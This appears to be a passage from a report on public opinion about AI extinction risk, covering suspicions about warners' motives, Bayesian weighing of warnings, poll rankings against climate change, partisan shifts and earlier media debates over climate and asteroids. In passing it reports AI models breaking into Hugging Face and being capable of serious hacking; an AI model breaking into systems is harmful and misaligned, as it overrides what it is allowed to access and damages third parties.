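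Accusations about motive were rare on the podcast. Koçak and colleagues sorted the reasoning of guests who played down extinction into 38 arguments. One speaker made the argument about status, and four made another that included the claim that people can use fear of doom to control regulation. None of the 38 was about selling products. Guests in long, friendly interviews may hesitate to accuse colleagues of bad faith, so the accusation is probably more common elsewhere. Pessimists questioned motives too. Six speakers argued that researchers and institutions ignore the danger partly because they find it unsettling.

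### Fear and scorn as signs of loyalty

The idea that people voice opinions to show loyalty comes mostly from political psychologists' research on subjects other than AI. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed about 1,500 Americans on climate change and found that those who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided along cultural lines, not the most worried. Kahan argues that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends, so it makes sense for people to think as their group does. The same holds for AI, because nobody's answer to a pollster changes the odds of a catastrophe.

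Some people give survey answers that they probably know to be wrong. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, and asked which showed more people. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters picked the Trump photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Most of the 15% were presumably defending their side rather than misjudging the picture. Some respondents who call an AI catastrophe almost certain, or impossible, may also be defending their side.

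On balance, party loyalty explains little of the overall level of fear of AI, but it may explain some of the recent change. It could explain the fear only if left and right differed in how much they fear AI, and Politico's and YouGov's polls give conflicting results on whether they do.

Loyalty to groups other than parties may also shape what people say about AI. An illustrator may condemn AI to show solidarity with other illustrators, and a programmer may sneer at "doomers" to fit in at a start-up. Researchers could look for this by randomly assigning people to give their views in private or in front of colleagues. Koçak and colleagues see loyalty more as a future danger than as the present cause of the dispute. They warn that a disagreement about forecasts and causes, which evidence can settle, could harden into a conflict of identity. People may also sincerely hold opinions they take from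 a group, so showing that loyalty shapes fear would not show that the fear is fake.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something, and warnings before there was a product

Some people have given up jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and Coxon left his job at Anthropic. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said only after he had refused that it would not take back former employees' shares.

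These cases are strong evidence against the charge that warnings are a bid for sales, at least for the people concerned. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that some commentators still didn't believe Coxon when he denied that his post was a marketing ploy. If they were right, he was trying to help his former employer by writing that none of the AI companies behaves responsibly. The cases are weaker evidence against the charge that warnings are a bid for prestige. Coxon, whom few people had heard of, had an audience of millions within days, and Kokotajlo became a widely read author. Both could have wanted fame, though giving up a well-paid job is a risky way to seek it.

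Other warnings came long before companies had chatbots to sell, so the idea can't have been invented to sell them. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Horvathova traces the modern discussion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about existential risks in 2002 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT.

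Early warnings could still bring money and standing. Scholars credit Bostrom with founding the academic study of existential risk, and *Superintelligence* reportedly influenced Musk so much that he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The age of an idea also doesn't explain why a company repeats it today. A company could use a sincere warning as advertising, and Serazio suggests this happens even without intent.

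### Why a motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real

Someone can tell the truth for selfish reasons. A burglar-alarm salesman profits when people fear burglary, but that doesn't tell his customers how many burglars there are. His interest affects how much they can learn from his warning, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is serious / chance of the warning if it is not)

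Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the danger is serious. The table shows what the listener should think after hearing three different speakers. All the percentages are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who would warn either way, because fear sells | 90% | 90% | 10% |
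| Executive who loses some sales by warning | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Employee who has to give up a job to warn | 10% | 1% | 53% |

If the executive would give the warning in any case, it carries no information, and the listener's estimate should stay at 10%. It should not fall to 5%, as it sometimes does when people dismiss the warning as marketing and therefore false. The employee's warning should raise the estimate most, because people seldom give up a job over a danger they don't believe in. The 53% estimate also depends on the employee judging the danger well, and a sincere person can be wrong.

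The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Jensen Huang sells chips to AI companies and would probably call the danger exaggerated whether or not it was, so his statements shouldn't change a listener's estimate of the danger either.

When a claim can be tested, the speaker's motive matters less. A few months after Altman dismissed the fuss over Mythos, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. Whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from its announcement, models of this kind turned out to be capable of serious hacking. Nobody can test a warning of human extinction this way, so listeners have to rely more on their judgement of the speaker.

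### How audiences judge a speaker's motive

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed students an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a respected public official argued for tougher or more lenient courts. The criminal had no influence when he asked for leniency, which would have helped him. When he asked for tougher courts, he was as persuasive as the official, although the students had no reason to think better of his character. This seems to be because he was arguing against his own interest.

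For *Causal Inferences About Communicators* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment at a local company's expense. Some had learned that he had close ties to business, or that he was speaking to a pro-business audience, so they expected him to side with the company. Others expected him to favour the environment. The speech persuaded the students more when it contradicted their expectations. They apparently reasoned that if neither his background nor his audience could explain his position, the facts probably did.

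The experiment also separated two reasons for doubting a speaker. Listeners may suspect reporting bias, where the speaker knows better but says what the audience wants to hear, or knowledge bias, where the speaker is honest but has seen only one side. Students who suspected that a speaker was telling the audience what it wanted to hear also thought him less sincere, but those who attributed his view to his background did not.

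Conduct also affects credibility. In two large online surveys, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) asked people to read about a climate researcher who advised the public to use less energy. People found the advice less credible and were less willing to follow it when the researcher had a large carbon footprint, such as from heavy energy use at home, even though the footprint has no bearing on whether the climate is warming. In a later study, the same team found that a researcher who cut their footprint regained much of the lost credibility.

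All these experiments used invented speakers, and the two older ones tested small groups of students on local political issues. Attari and colleagues measured willingness to follow advice, and people might distrust a hypocrite's advice without doubting the science behind it. None of the studies was about AI, but together they give a plausible account of how listeners might judge a warning from a company head.

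### One chief executive, two readings

When Amodei says that AI could do catastrophic damage, listeners who assume that frightening customers costs him sales should find him unusually persuasive, like the criminal asking for tougher courts. Listeners who share Serazio's view of the industry will think he is praising his product, more like the criminal asking for leniency. Few listeners have seen an AI company's accounts, so the effect of his warning depends on what they believe about how these companies make money.

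His request for a slowdown is just as ambiguous. A company that slows down gives up revenue, so the request looks like a sacrifice. But if every company slows down, the leading ones stay ahead, and a law requiring expensive testing would be harder on newcomers. Listeners may give him more credit for steps that bind only Anthropic, such as admitting outside evaluators, than for steps that also bind his rivals.

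A listener who suspects reporting bias thinks Amodei exaggerates for investors, while one who suspects knowledge bias thinks he believes what he says because he has spent years among people who fear extinction. Coxon's resignation answers the first complaint in his case but not the second, since he worked among the same people. A warning from someone outside those circles, such as a general or an insurance executive, might persuade the second listener more.

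Amodei's most obvious problem is that he warns about a technology while continuing to build it, like the climate researcher in Attari and colleagues' study who recommends saving energy but leaves the heating on. Anthropic answers that if cautious companies stopped, less cautious ones would take the lead. That may be right, but listeners have to follow a strategic argument to accept it, while the contradiction is easy to see. The later climate study suggests that a visible change of conduct would restore more trust than a better explanation.

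Researchers could test this in a single experiment by showing people the same warning from a chief executive, a rival company's chief executive, an employee who has resigned, or a professor without ties to industry. They could also tell some readers that such warnings tend to attract investors, and others that they tend to drive customers away. If Walster and her colleagues were right, this information should change how much readers believe the executives but have little effect on how much they believe the professor. The closest evidence so far comes from Engagious's focus groups, where the account of the Hugging Face break-in worked better than the executives' worries, perhaps because it didn't require trust in an executive.

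### Trust in the leaders of AI companies

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% said "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The poll that The Straits Times reported the same month found that many Americans also doubted that AI companies can regulate themselves, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

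Many people worry despite this distrust. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of Americans must be both concerned and distrustful. People who trusted the leaders made up less than a third of the concerned, so most people who worry about AI and human survival aren't worried because they trust the executives who warn about it.

The trust question can't show whether people think the warnings are sincere. One person who distrusts Altman may think he exaggerates the danger to attract investors. Another may think he plays it down. A third may believe his warnings and distrust him because he keeps building the technology anyway. All three would tell Quinnipiac that they don't trust him at all, but only the first thinks he is hyping the danger.

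No widely reported poll seems to have asked whether people think the warnings are sincere. Commentators often accuse the people giving warnings of hype and status-seeking, but it is unclear how many members of the public agree. A pollster could ask whether company heads who warn of extinction mainly believe what they say, mainly want money or attention, or both equally. The question would need the last option because a respondent could agree with Serazio that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". The pollster should also ask separately about researchers who have resigned, because people may judge Coxon differently from Altman.

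## Where does AI rank beside climate change and other threats in public concern?

In spring 2026, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics than of climate change. But when a pollster asked the previous summer what was most likely to wipe out humanity, about twice as many picked climate change as AI. The results don't conflict, because the questions were about different harms.

A pollster can rank threats fairly only by asking the same people about all of them in the same way. Quinnipiac's 73% for AI and human survival looks far higher than the 52% of Americans who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about climate change ending the human race. But the YouGov figure is three years older and comes from a different pollster, which used a different scale and kind of sample.

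### Fears about politics and jobs

Since 2014, Chapman University has regularly asked Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things, and ranked them by the share who are "afraid" or "very afraid". For the 2026 survey, the research centre NORC questioned 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Corrupt government officials ranked first at 61.1%, followed by American involvement in another world war at 58%. AI harming the political process ranked third at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh at 49.7%.

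Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that both AI fears ranked above climate change. But climate change ranked just above two other AI fears, that it will replace people at work and that it will harm personal relationships. Whether AI ranks above climate change therefore depends on which of its effects the survey item names.

None of these items mentions extinction or loss of control. Someone who fears that AI will harm politics may be thinking of faked videos of candidates. Corrupt officials top the list year after year, so part of that fear may also be about politicians rather than AI.

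The survey's margin of error is 3.79 points, which is too large to establish the order of the third to tenth fears, as Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* notes. The article also states that 2026 was the first year with questions about AI, but Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) includes one. In 2025, 49.2% feared AI replacing people in the workforce, and 41.5% feared climate change affecting the place where they live. The questions about AI in politics and the economy seem to be the new ones. If so, AI entered the top ten partly because Chapman began asking them.

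Comparing percentages between years is risky too, because a different company, SSRS, ran the 2025 survey, according to Chapman University's *CSAF Wave 11 Methodology Report* (2025). The share afraid of corrupt officials fell by 8 points between the two surveys, which may be due more to the change of company than to less corruption.

### Causes of human extinction, side by side

In YouGov's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American citizens chose up to three of eleven causes as the "most likely to cause human extinction". Robots and AI came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Twelve percent chose a religious apocalypse, and 3% chose zombies.

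In April 2023 YouGov had instead asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about each of nine causes. AI again ranked fifth, but 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Respondents could express concern about any number of the causes, and one in ten were concerned about all nine.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to type in the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. They sorted the answers into categories with a small OpenAI model and checked the results by hand. After weighting, they estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI and 58% would name climate change.

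| Possible cause | US, April 2023: at least somewhat concerned | Britain, spring 2023: picked from a list, up to three | Britain, July–August 2024: named without a list | US, August 2025: picked from a list, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 66% | 55% | 42% | 55% |
| Climate change | 52% | 38% | 58% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 29% | 37% | 26% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 37% | 20% | 25% | 22% |
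| AI | 46% | 17% | 9% | 16% |
| Source | YouGov | YouGov | Elsey and Moss | YouGov |

Each column is a separate survey, so the order within a column is more informative than the differences across a row. AI ranks below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics in all four surveys. It ranks above asteroids only in the question about concern, where respondents could name as many causes as they liked.

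The two British surveys suggest that AI doesn't come readily to mind as a cause of extinction. YouGov's respondents chose from a list and seem to have picked about two causes on average, while Elsey and Moss gave no list and about nine in ten of their respondents named three. Percentages should therefore be higher in Elsey and Moss's survey. They were for climate change, but only 9% named AI, compared with 17% in YouGov's survey. Elsey and Moss guess that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out because it might look silly. Nobody has tested either guess, but embarrassment was probably the weaker influence, since respondents were typing to a researcher they would never meet.

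Familiarity with AI may also affect its rank. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. About 70% of each group worried about nuclear weapons, so frequent users found AI nearly as worrying. In Chapman's 2026 survey, however, weekly users were less likely to fear AI's effect on politics (46%) than people who never use it (55%). The surveys asked different questions, and the frequent users in 2023 were early adopters who may have been following the debate more closely than most.

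AI's rank is harder to judge from international surveys. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, questioned about 150,000 people in 142 countries in 2019. Roughly seven in ten called climate change a serious threat to people in their country over the next 20 years. About three in ten expected AI mostly to harm people over the same period, and about four in ten expected it mostly to help. The two questions aren't directly comparable because only the AI question offered a favourable answer. In 2017, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, commissioned a survey in eight countries in which about 84% called climate change a global catastrophic risk. That question concerned catastrophe rather than extinction, and both surveys predate ChatGPT.

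The news can change these rankings quickly. YouGov found that 43% of Britons named nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction in January 2022, and 61% did after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, while every other cause stayed about the same. By spring 2023 the figure had fallen to 55%. The share naming AI rose to 17% that spring, from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016, which YouGov connects with the sensational headlines of the time. All four surveys predate the break-ins of July 2026 and the warnings of September, so AI may since have moved up.

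### Democrats, Republicans and AI

Americans are much more divided by party over climate change than over AI. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans named climate change as a likely cause of extinction, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans named AI.

That small Republican lead may come from the question format, because Republicans who don't choose climate change have a choice left for another threat. Republicans also named asteroids and a religious apocalypse more often than Democrats did. Elsey and Moss suggest the same explanation for a similar pattern in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI and were less likely than left-leaning voters to name climate change.

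By September 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In Politico's poll, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* (2026). In each party, 17% thought it almost certain. The two sides differed more over whether to pause AI development. The Blaze, which sorted respondents by their 2024 vote, reports that 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanted a pause.

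Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the best record of how the parties changed places. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the share who were more concerned, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | More concerned party |
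|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 |

Roser gives the 2026 sample as 3,488 adults. If about half belonged to each side, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 3 or 4 points, so the Democratic lead is probably real. Most of the difference came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63% between 2023 and 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties didn't change significantly.

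Pew's question covers everything from chatbots to hiring software, so the change may have little to do with fear of extinction. Over two years the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share barely moved. Pew finished interviewing in June, before the summer's break-ins and Trump's "hoax" posts, so those events can't have caused the reversal.

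Some questions produce much wider partisan gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September poll for *The Economist*. The Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans in AP-NORC's poll thought AI was developing too fast. But a CBS News poll, also conducted by YouGov and in almost the same week as the *Economist* poll, found that views on AI didn't closely follow partisanship. Democrats and Republicans may differ mainly in how strongly they express a worry that most of them share, which would widen the gap on an answer such as "very serious".

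### Is AI following the same course as climate change?

The partisan divide over climate change developed over years. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright traced it in Gallup polls, which ask whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In 1997 about half of the people in each party thought so. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats did, but only about four in ten Republicans. In a Pew survey in 2022, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. The gap had grown over the previous decade because Democrats became more worried while Republicans' concern stayed the same.

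Opinion on AI and extinction has moved in a similar way. YouGov found liberals and conservatives about equally concerned in 2023, and by September 2026 only liberals had become more concerned. On AI in general, the parties have shifted faster than they did on climate change. In Pew's surveys, a 13-point Republican lead in concern became a 7-point Democratic lead in three years, a swing of 20 points. In Gallup's polls, the partisan gap on climate change took eleven years to grow by roughly 30 points.

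But the party more concerned about AI has already changed, which hasn't happened with climate change in these polls. Republicans were more concerned while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats overtook them after Trump returned to office and embraced the industry. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats were also more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. These changes look like a reaction to who holds power, and could reverse again under a Democratic president.

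The Washington Times (2026) also connects the shift with Trump's return. It reports that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of them. That description is odd, because 35% of Democrats in the same survey said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

Neither party has made AI its own issue yet, and few Americans told AP-NORC that either party had an advantage in handling it. People worried about AI can find leaders on both sides. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a September forum in Washington where Sanders and Bannon were the main speakers.

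AI's environmental impact is the issue that could most easily split voters along the same party lines as climate change. In another Associated Press poll that month, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The Democratic share had risen over the previous half year. If politicians come to discuss AI mainly in terms of electricity and emissions, voters may fall back on their existing views on climate change. So far, though, support for limits on new data centres has been about 60% regardless of party.

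A few more years of polling could show whether AI is becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did. The strongest sign would be a gap between the parties that kept growing on an unchanged question and survived a change of president, as the climate gap has. Another would be wider division among the best-informed people, as Kahan found for climate change. Pollsters would also need to repeat Politico's question about the destruction of humanity. A 9-point gap on that question could mean that both parties still see roughly the same danger and disagree about who should handle it. If the gap grew toward 40 points, they would be disagreeing about the danger itself.

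### Why people call a threat grave and still rank it low

In the poll Jain reported, more than a quarter of voters thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. Climate change also ranks low as a priority, though not as low as AI. In January 2023, 37% of Americans told Pew that it should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which placed it 17th out of 21 issues.

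Some of the gap comes from the questions, because voters asked for their top two issues have to leave out prices or health care to name AI. When a question doesn't force such a choice, people support preparing even for threats they consider unlikely. In a January 2022 YouGov poll, 72% of Britons thought the government should prepare for the bees dying out, though only 16% rated this among the most likely causes of extinction.

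Psychologists also point to distance. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, an event can feel remote because it is far off in time or place, affects people unlike oneself, or may never happen. People think about remote events more abstractly than near ones. A voter can picture the rent going up next month, including the amount and the conversation with the landlord, but not how an AI would kill everyone.

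AI catastrophe is remote mainly because it may never happen and resembles nothing people have lived through, although it would affect everybody and Hubinger's estimate concerns the next ten years. The public may also place it further off than Hubinger does. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten. People who expect a catastrophe centuries from now can reasonably worry first about immediate concerns such as rent.

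Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs made much the same argument when discussing their poll. They think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change that. As an example, they cite voters' opposition to banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which AI already affects most.

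Judging by research on climate change, distance probably explains less of AI's low ranking than it seems to. In a 2023 review, Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute found that most people see climate change as happening now and close to home. Experiments that made it feel closer didn't reliably lead people to do more about it. If climate change remains a low priority even though people think it has arrived, making AI catastrophe feel closer may not raise its ranking either.

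People may also judge extinction less exceptional than those who warn about it do. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants considered a future without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. They then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second futures or between the second and third.

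Parfit thought the last step to extinction was by far the worst, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Fewer than a quarter of participants in the basic version agreed. Most considered extinction terrible and wanted to prevent it, but they seem to have counted mainly the people who would die. By that count the first step is worse, because with 8 billion people alive it kills 6.4 billion and the last kills 1.6 billion.

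More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers drew attention away from the deaths. Almost half did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, about half when participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when they were told that humanity would otherwise have a future much better than the present. People can therefore follow Parfit's reasoning, but most don't arrive at it unprompted. A speaker who says that AI could "end humanity" may be thinking of the lost future, while listeners picture a very large number of deaths and so group AI with nuclear war.

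*How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing human extinction, but they saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and participants thought the chance would have to be about 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. Arguments for ranking it higher changed their judgements very little.

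A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, several times the death toll of the Second World War. By that measure the public ranks extinction too low, but people may reasonably distrust the 5% guess or doubt that spending more would reduce the risk. They may also think that certain suffering today matters more than possible deaths later. Coleman and colleagues' finding fits with widespread worry and low priority, since someone who puts the risk at 5% can be worried about it and still vote based on food prices.

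The 30% threshold doesn't fit the voters who told Jain that extinction from AI was likely. If "likely" means more than 50%, they are well past the threshold, yet only about one in thirteen named AI. Some may have agreed with the statement without believing it that firmly. Others may think that society should put survival first but that their own vote won't help. Asking the same people to estimate the risk as a percentage, rank the issues and say what they think a government could achieve would show which explanation is right.

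## How did earlier warnings about distant disasters fare in the media?

Scientists brought nuclear winter to the general public's attention in 1983, global warming in 1988 and asteroid impacts in 1989. Journalists, politicians and rival scientists responded with much the same drama, jokes and suspicion that AI warnings attract now. Those three debates have developed over decades, which makes them useful precedents as far as AI resembles the older dangers.

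### Climate change

In the summer of 1988, during a North American heat wave and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that people were warming the planet. Most newspaper coverage that year and the next stressed the human role, as scientists did. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how the coverage changed after that. They searched four leading American newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, for "global warming" and found 3,543 news articles from 1988 to 2002. They coded a sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether people cause the warming. Of those articles, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain all the warming. Another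 35.29% presented both views but emphasised human causes, 6.18% emphasised doubts about human causes, and 5.88% mentioned only human causes.

Balance is a sensible rule for reporting a dispute over taxes, but in science it can replace checking, because a reporter without the time or training to judge a claim can quote an opponent instead. Boykoff and Boykoff compared the articles with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, and found that in every year from 1990 the coverage was significantly more balanced than the science justified. This is a little harsh on the early 1990s, because the IPCC's first report, in 1990, still allowed that natural variability might explain much of the warming so far. The IPCC did not describe a "discernible" human influence until its second report, in 1995.

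According to a plan leaked in 1998, oil companies, conservative policy groups and trade associations intended to spend $600,000 on media relations to increase doubt about climate science in the news. They would judge the campaign's success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about the science.

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 articles about how to respond to global warming. They found that 78.2% gave similar attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, mandatory ones, and they counted this as bias too. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that the paper confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. Measurements can show that people are warming the planet without showing whether a mandatory limit is better than a voluntary one. Boykoff and Boykoff did not survey readers. Inkstain's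 *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) says that surveys had repeatedly found the American public accepting the scientific consensus, which suggests that balanced articles misled readers less than Boykoff and Boykoff feared.

This kind of balance later became uncommon. Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues coded nearly 5,000 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries, and judged about 90% of them accurate on the human role in climate change. Several conservative papers were less accurate. Readers today are less likely to see a false debate than to see no climate story at all, since by Simon's count about 2% of news stories covered the subject.

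Opponents of climate policy changed their arguments too. For *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) collected 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs. Trained coders sorted 87,178 paragraphs by the claim they made. A computer program trained on those examples sorted about 4.6 million more, and 515,005 paragraphs contained a contrarian claim.

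Denials that the planet is warming, that people cause it or that it does harm held steady or declined as a share of the think tanks' claims. In the early 2000s the think tanks mostly disputed models and data, but from 2005 they increasingly accused scientists, campaigners, journalists and politicians of alarmism, bias, hypocrisy or conspiracy. These accusations peaked in 2006 and 2007, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award, and reached a higher peak in late 2009 and early 2010, after someone stole and published climate scientists' emails. In spring 2009, when Congress was debating a limit on emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies do harm.

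Coan and colleagues could match 14 of the think tanks with funding records. Those that drew more of their money from ten leading conservative donors devoted more of their claims to attacking climate science and scientists. The sample is small, and donors could easily have chosen groups that already argued this way. The study also covers only prominent contrarians, so it shows what they said but not how often the public heard it. *Hierarchical machine learning models can identify stimuli of climate change misinformation* (Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues, 2024) found that more than half of the contrarian claims in a sample drawn from five million climate tweets attacked people or organisations involved with the issue.

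*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) tested the charge of alarmism by gathering studies that compared IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models predicted, and temperatures rose about as expected. The IPCC's 1990 report, however, projected too much warming and sea level rise.

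Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". On their account, scientists value restraint and so ask for stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and some also fear being called alarmists. This explanation is less well supported than the finding that the IPCC didn't exaggerate. Only a few projections are old enough to check, and underestimates can also come from ordinary difficulties such as modelling ice sheets. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, disputes the stronger claim that scientists badly underestimated the problem. In comments for Science Feedback, a website where scientists check press articles, he says that their projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

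Critics who think scientists exaggerate on purpose often quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who said that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and play down their doubts. In the full passage, he described a conflict between telling the whole truth and getting media coverage, and hoped scientists could be both honest and effective.

### The asteroid "giggle factor"

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits Earth about once in 100,000 years, and one somewhat larger could darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Few people thought about this before 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who helped draw attention to the danger, recorded what happened in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998).

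Researchers called the usual reaction the "giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalled that people would laugh and ask "when was the last time?", according to The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern in a speech, columnists and humorists mocked him, and Chapman heard that he was angry with the aide who had arranged it. Scientists were wary too. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the present danger of impacts, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion. After an appeal they allowed a poster but no talk.

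There were also sober reasons to give asteroids low priority. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, estimated that a global impact catastrophe might kill 1.5 billion people once in 500,000 years, an average of 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million from smoking. They granted that the end of civilisation may belong in a different category from smoking, but said that anyone who thinks so should also compare impacts with pandemics and other unlikely disasters.

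In 1990 a House committee directed NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. The detection group proposed six telescopes, at $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The deflection group met in 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and kept the press out. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, attended, as did other supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had argued that very small asteroids, which resembled the missiles SDI was meant to shoot down, were a great danger. Astronomers pointed out that such asteroids burn up in the atmosphere.

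Reporters suspected that weapons scientists were warning about asteroids because they needed work after the Cold War. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Others suspected that astronomers wanted telescopes. NASA sent Congress brief, watered-down reports and issued no press release. In early 1993 a poll by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, found that only 25% of the public had heard of the asteroid hazard.

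In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, leaving black spots as large as Earth that people could see with small telescopes. Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the last fragment had fallen. A year later public fascination had faded, and NASA sent Congress a ten-year, $60 million plan but recommended not starting it, for lack of money.

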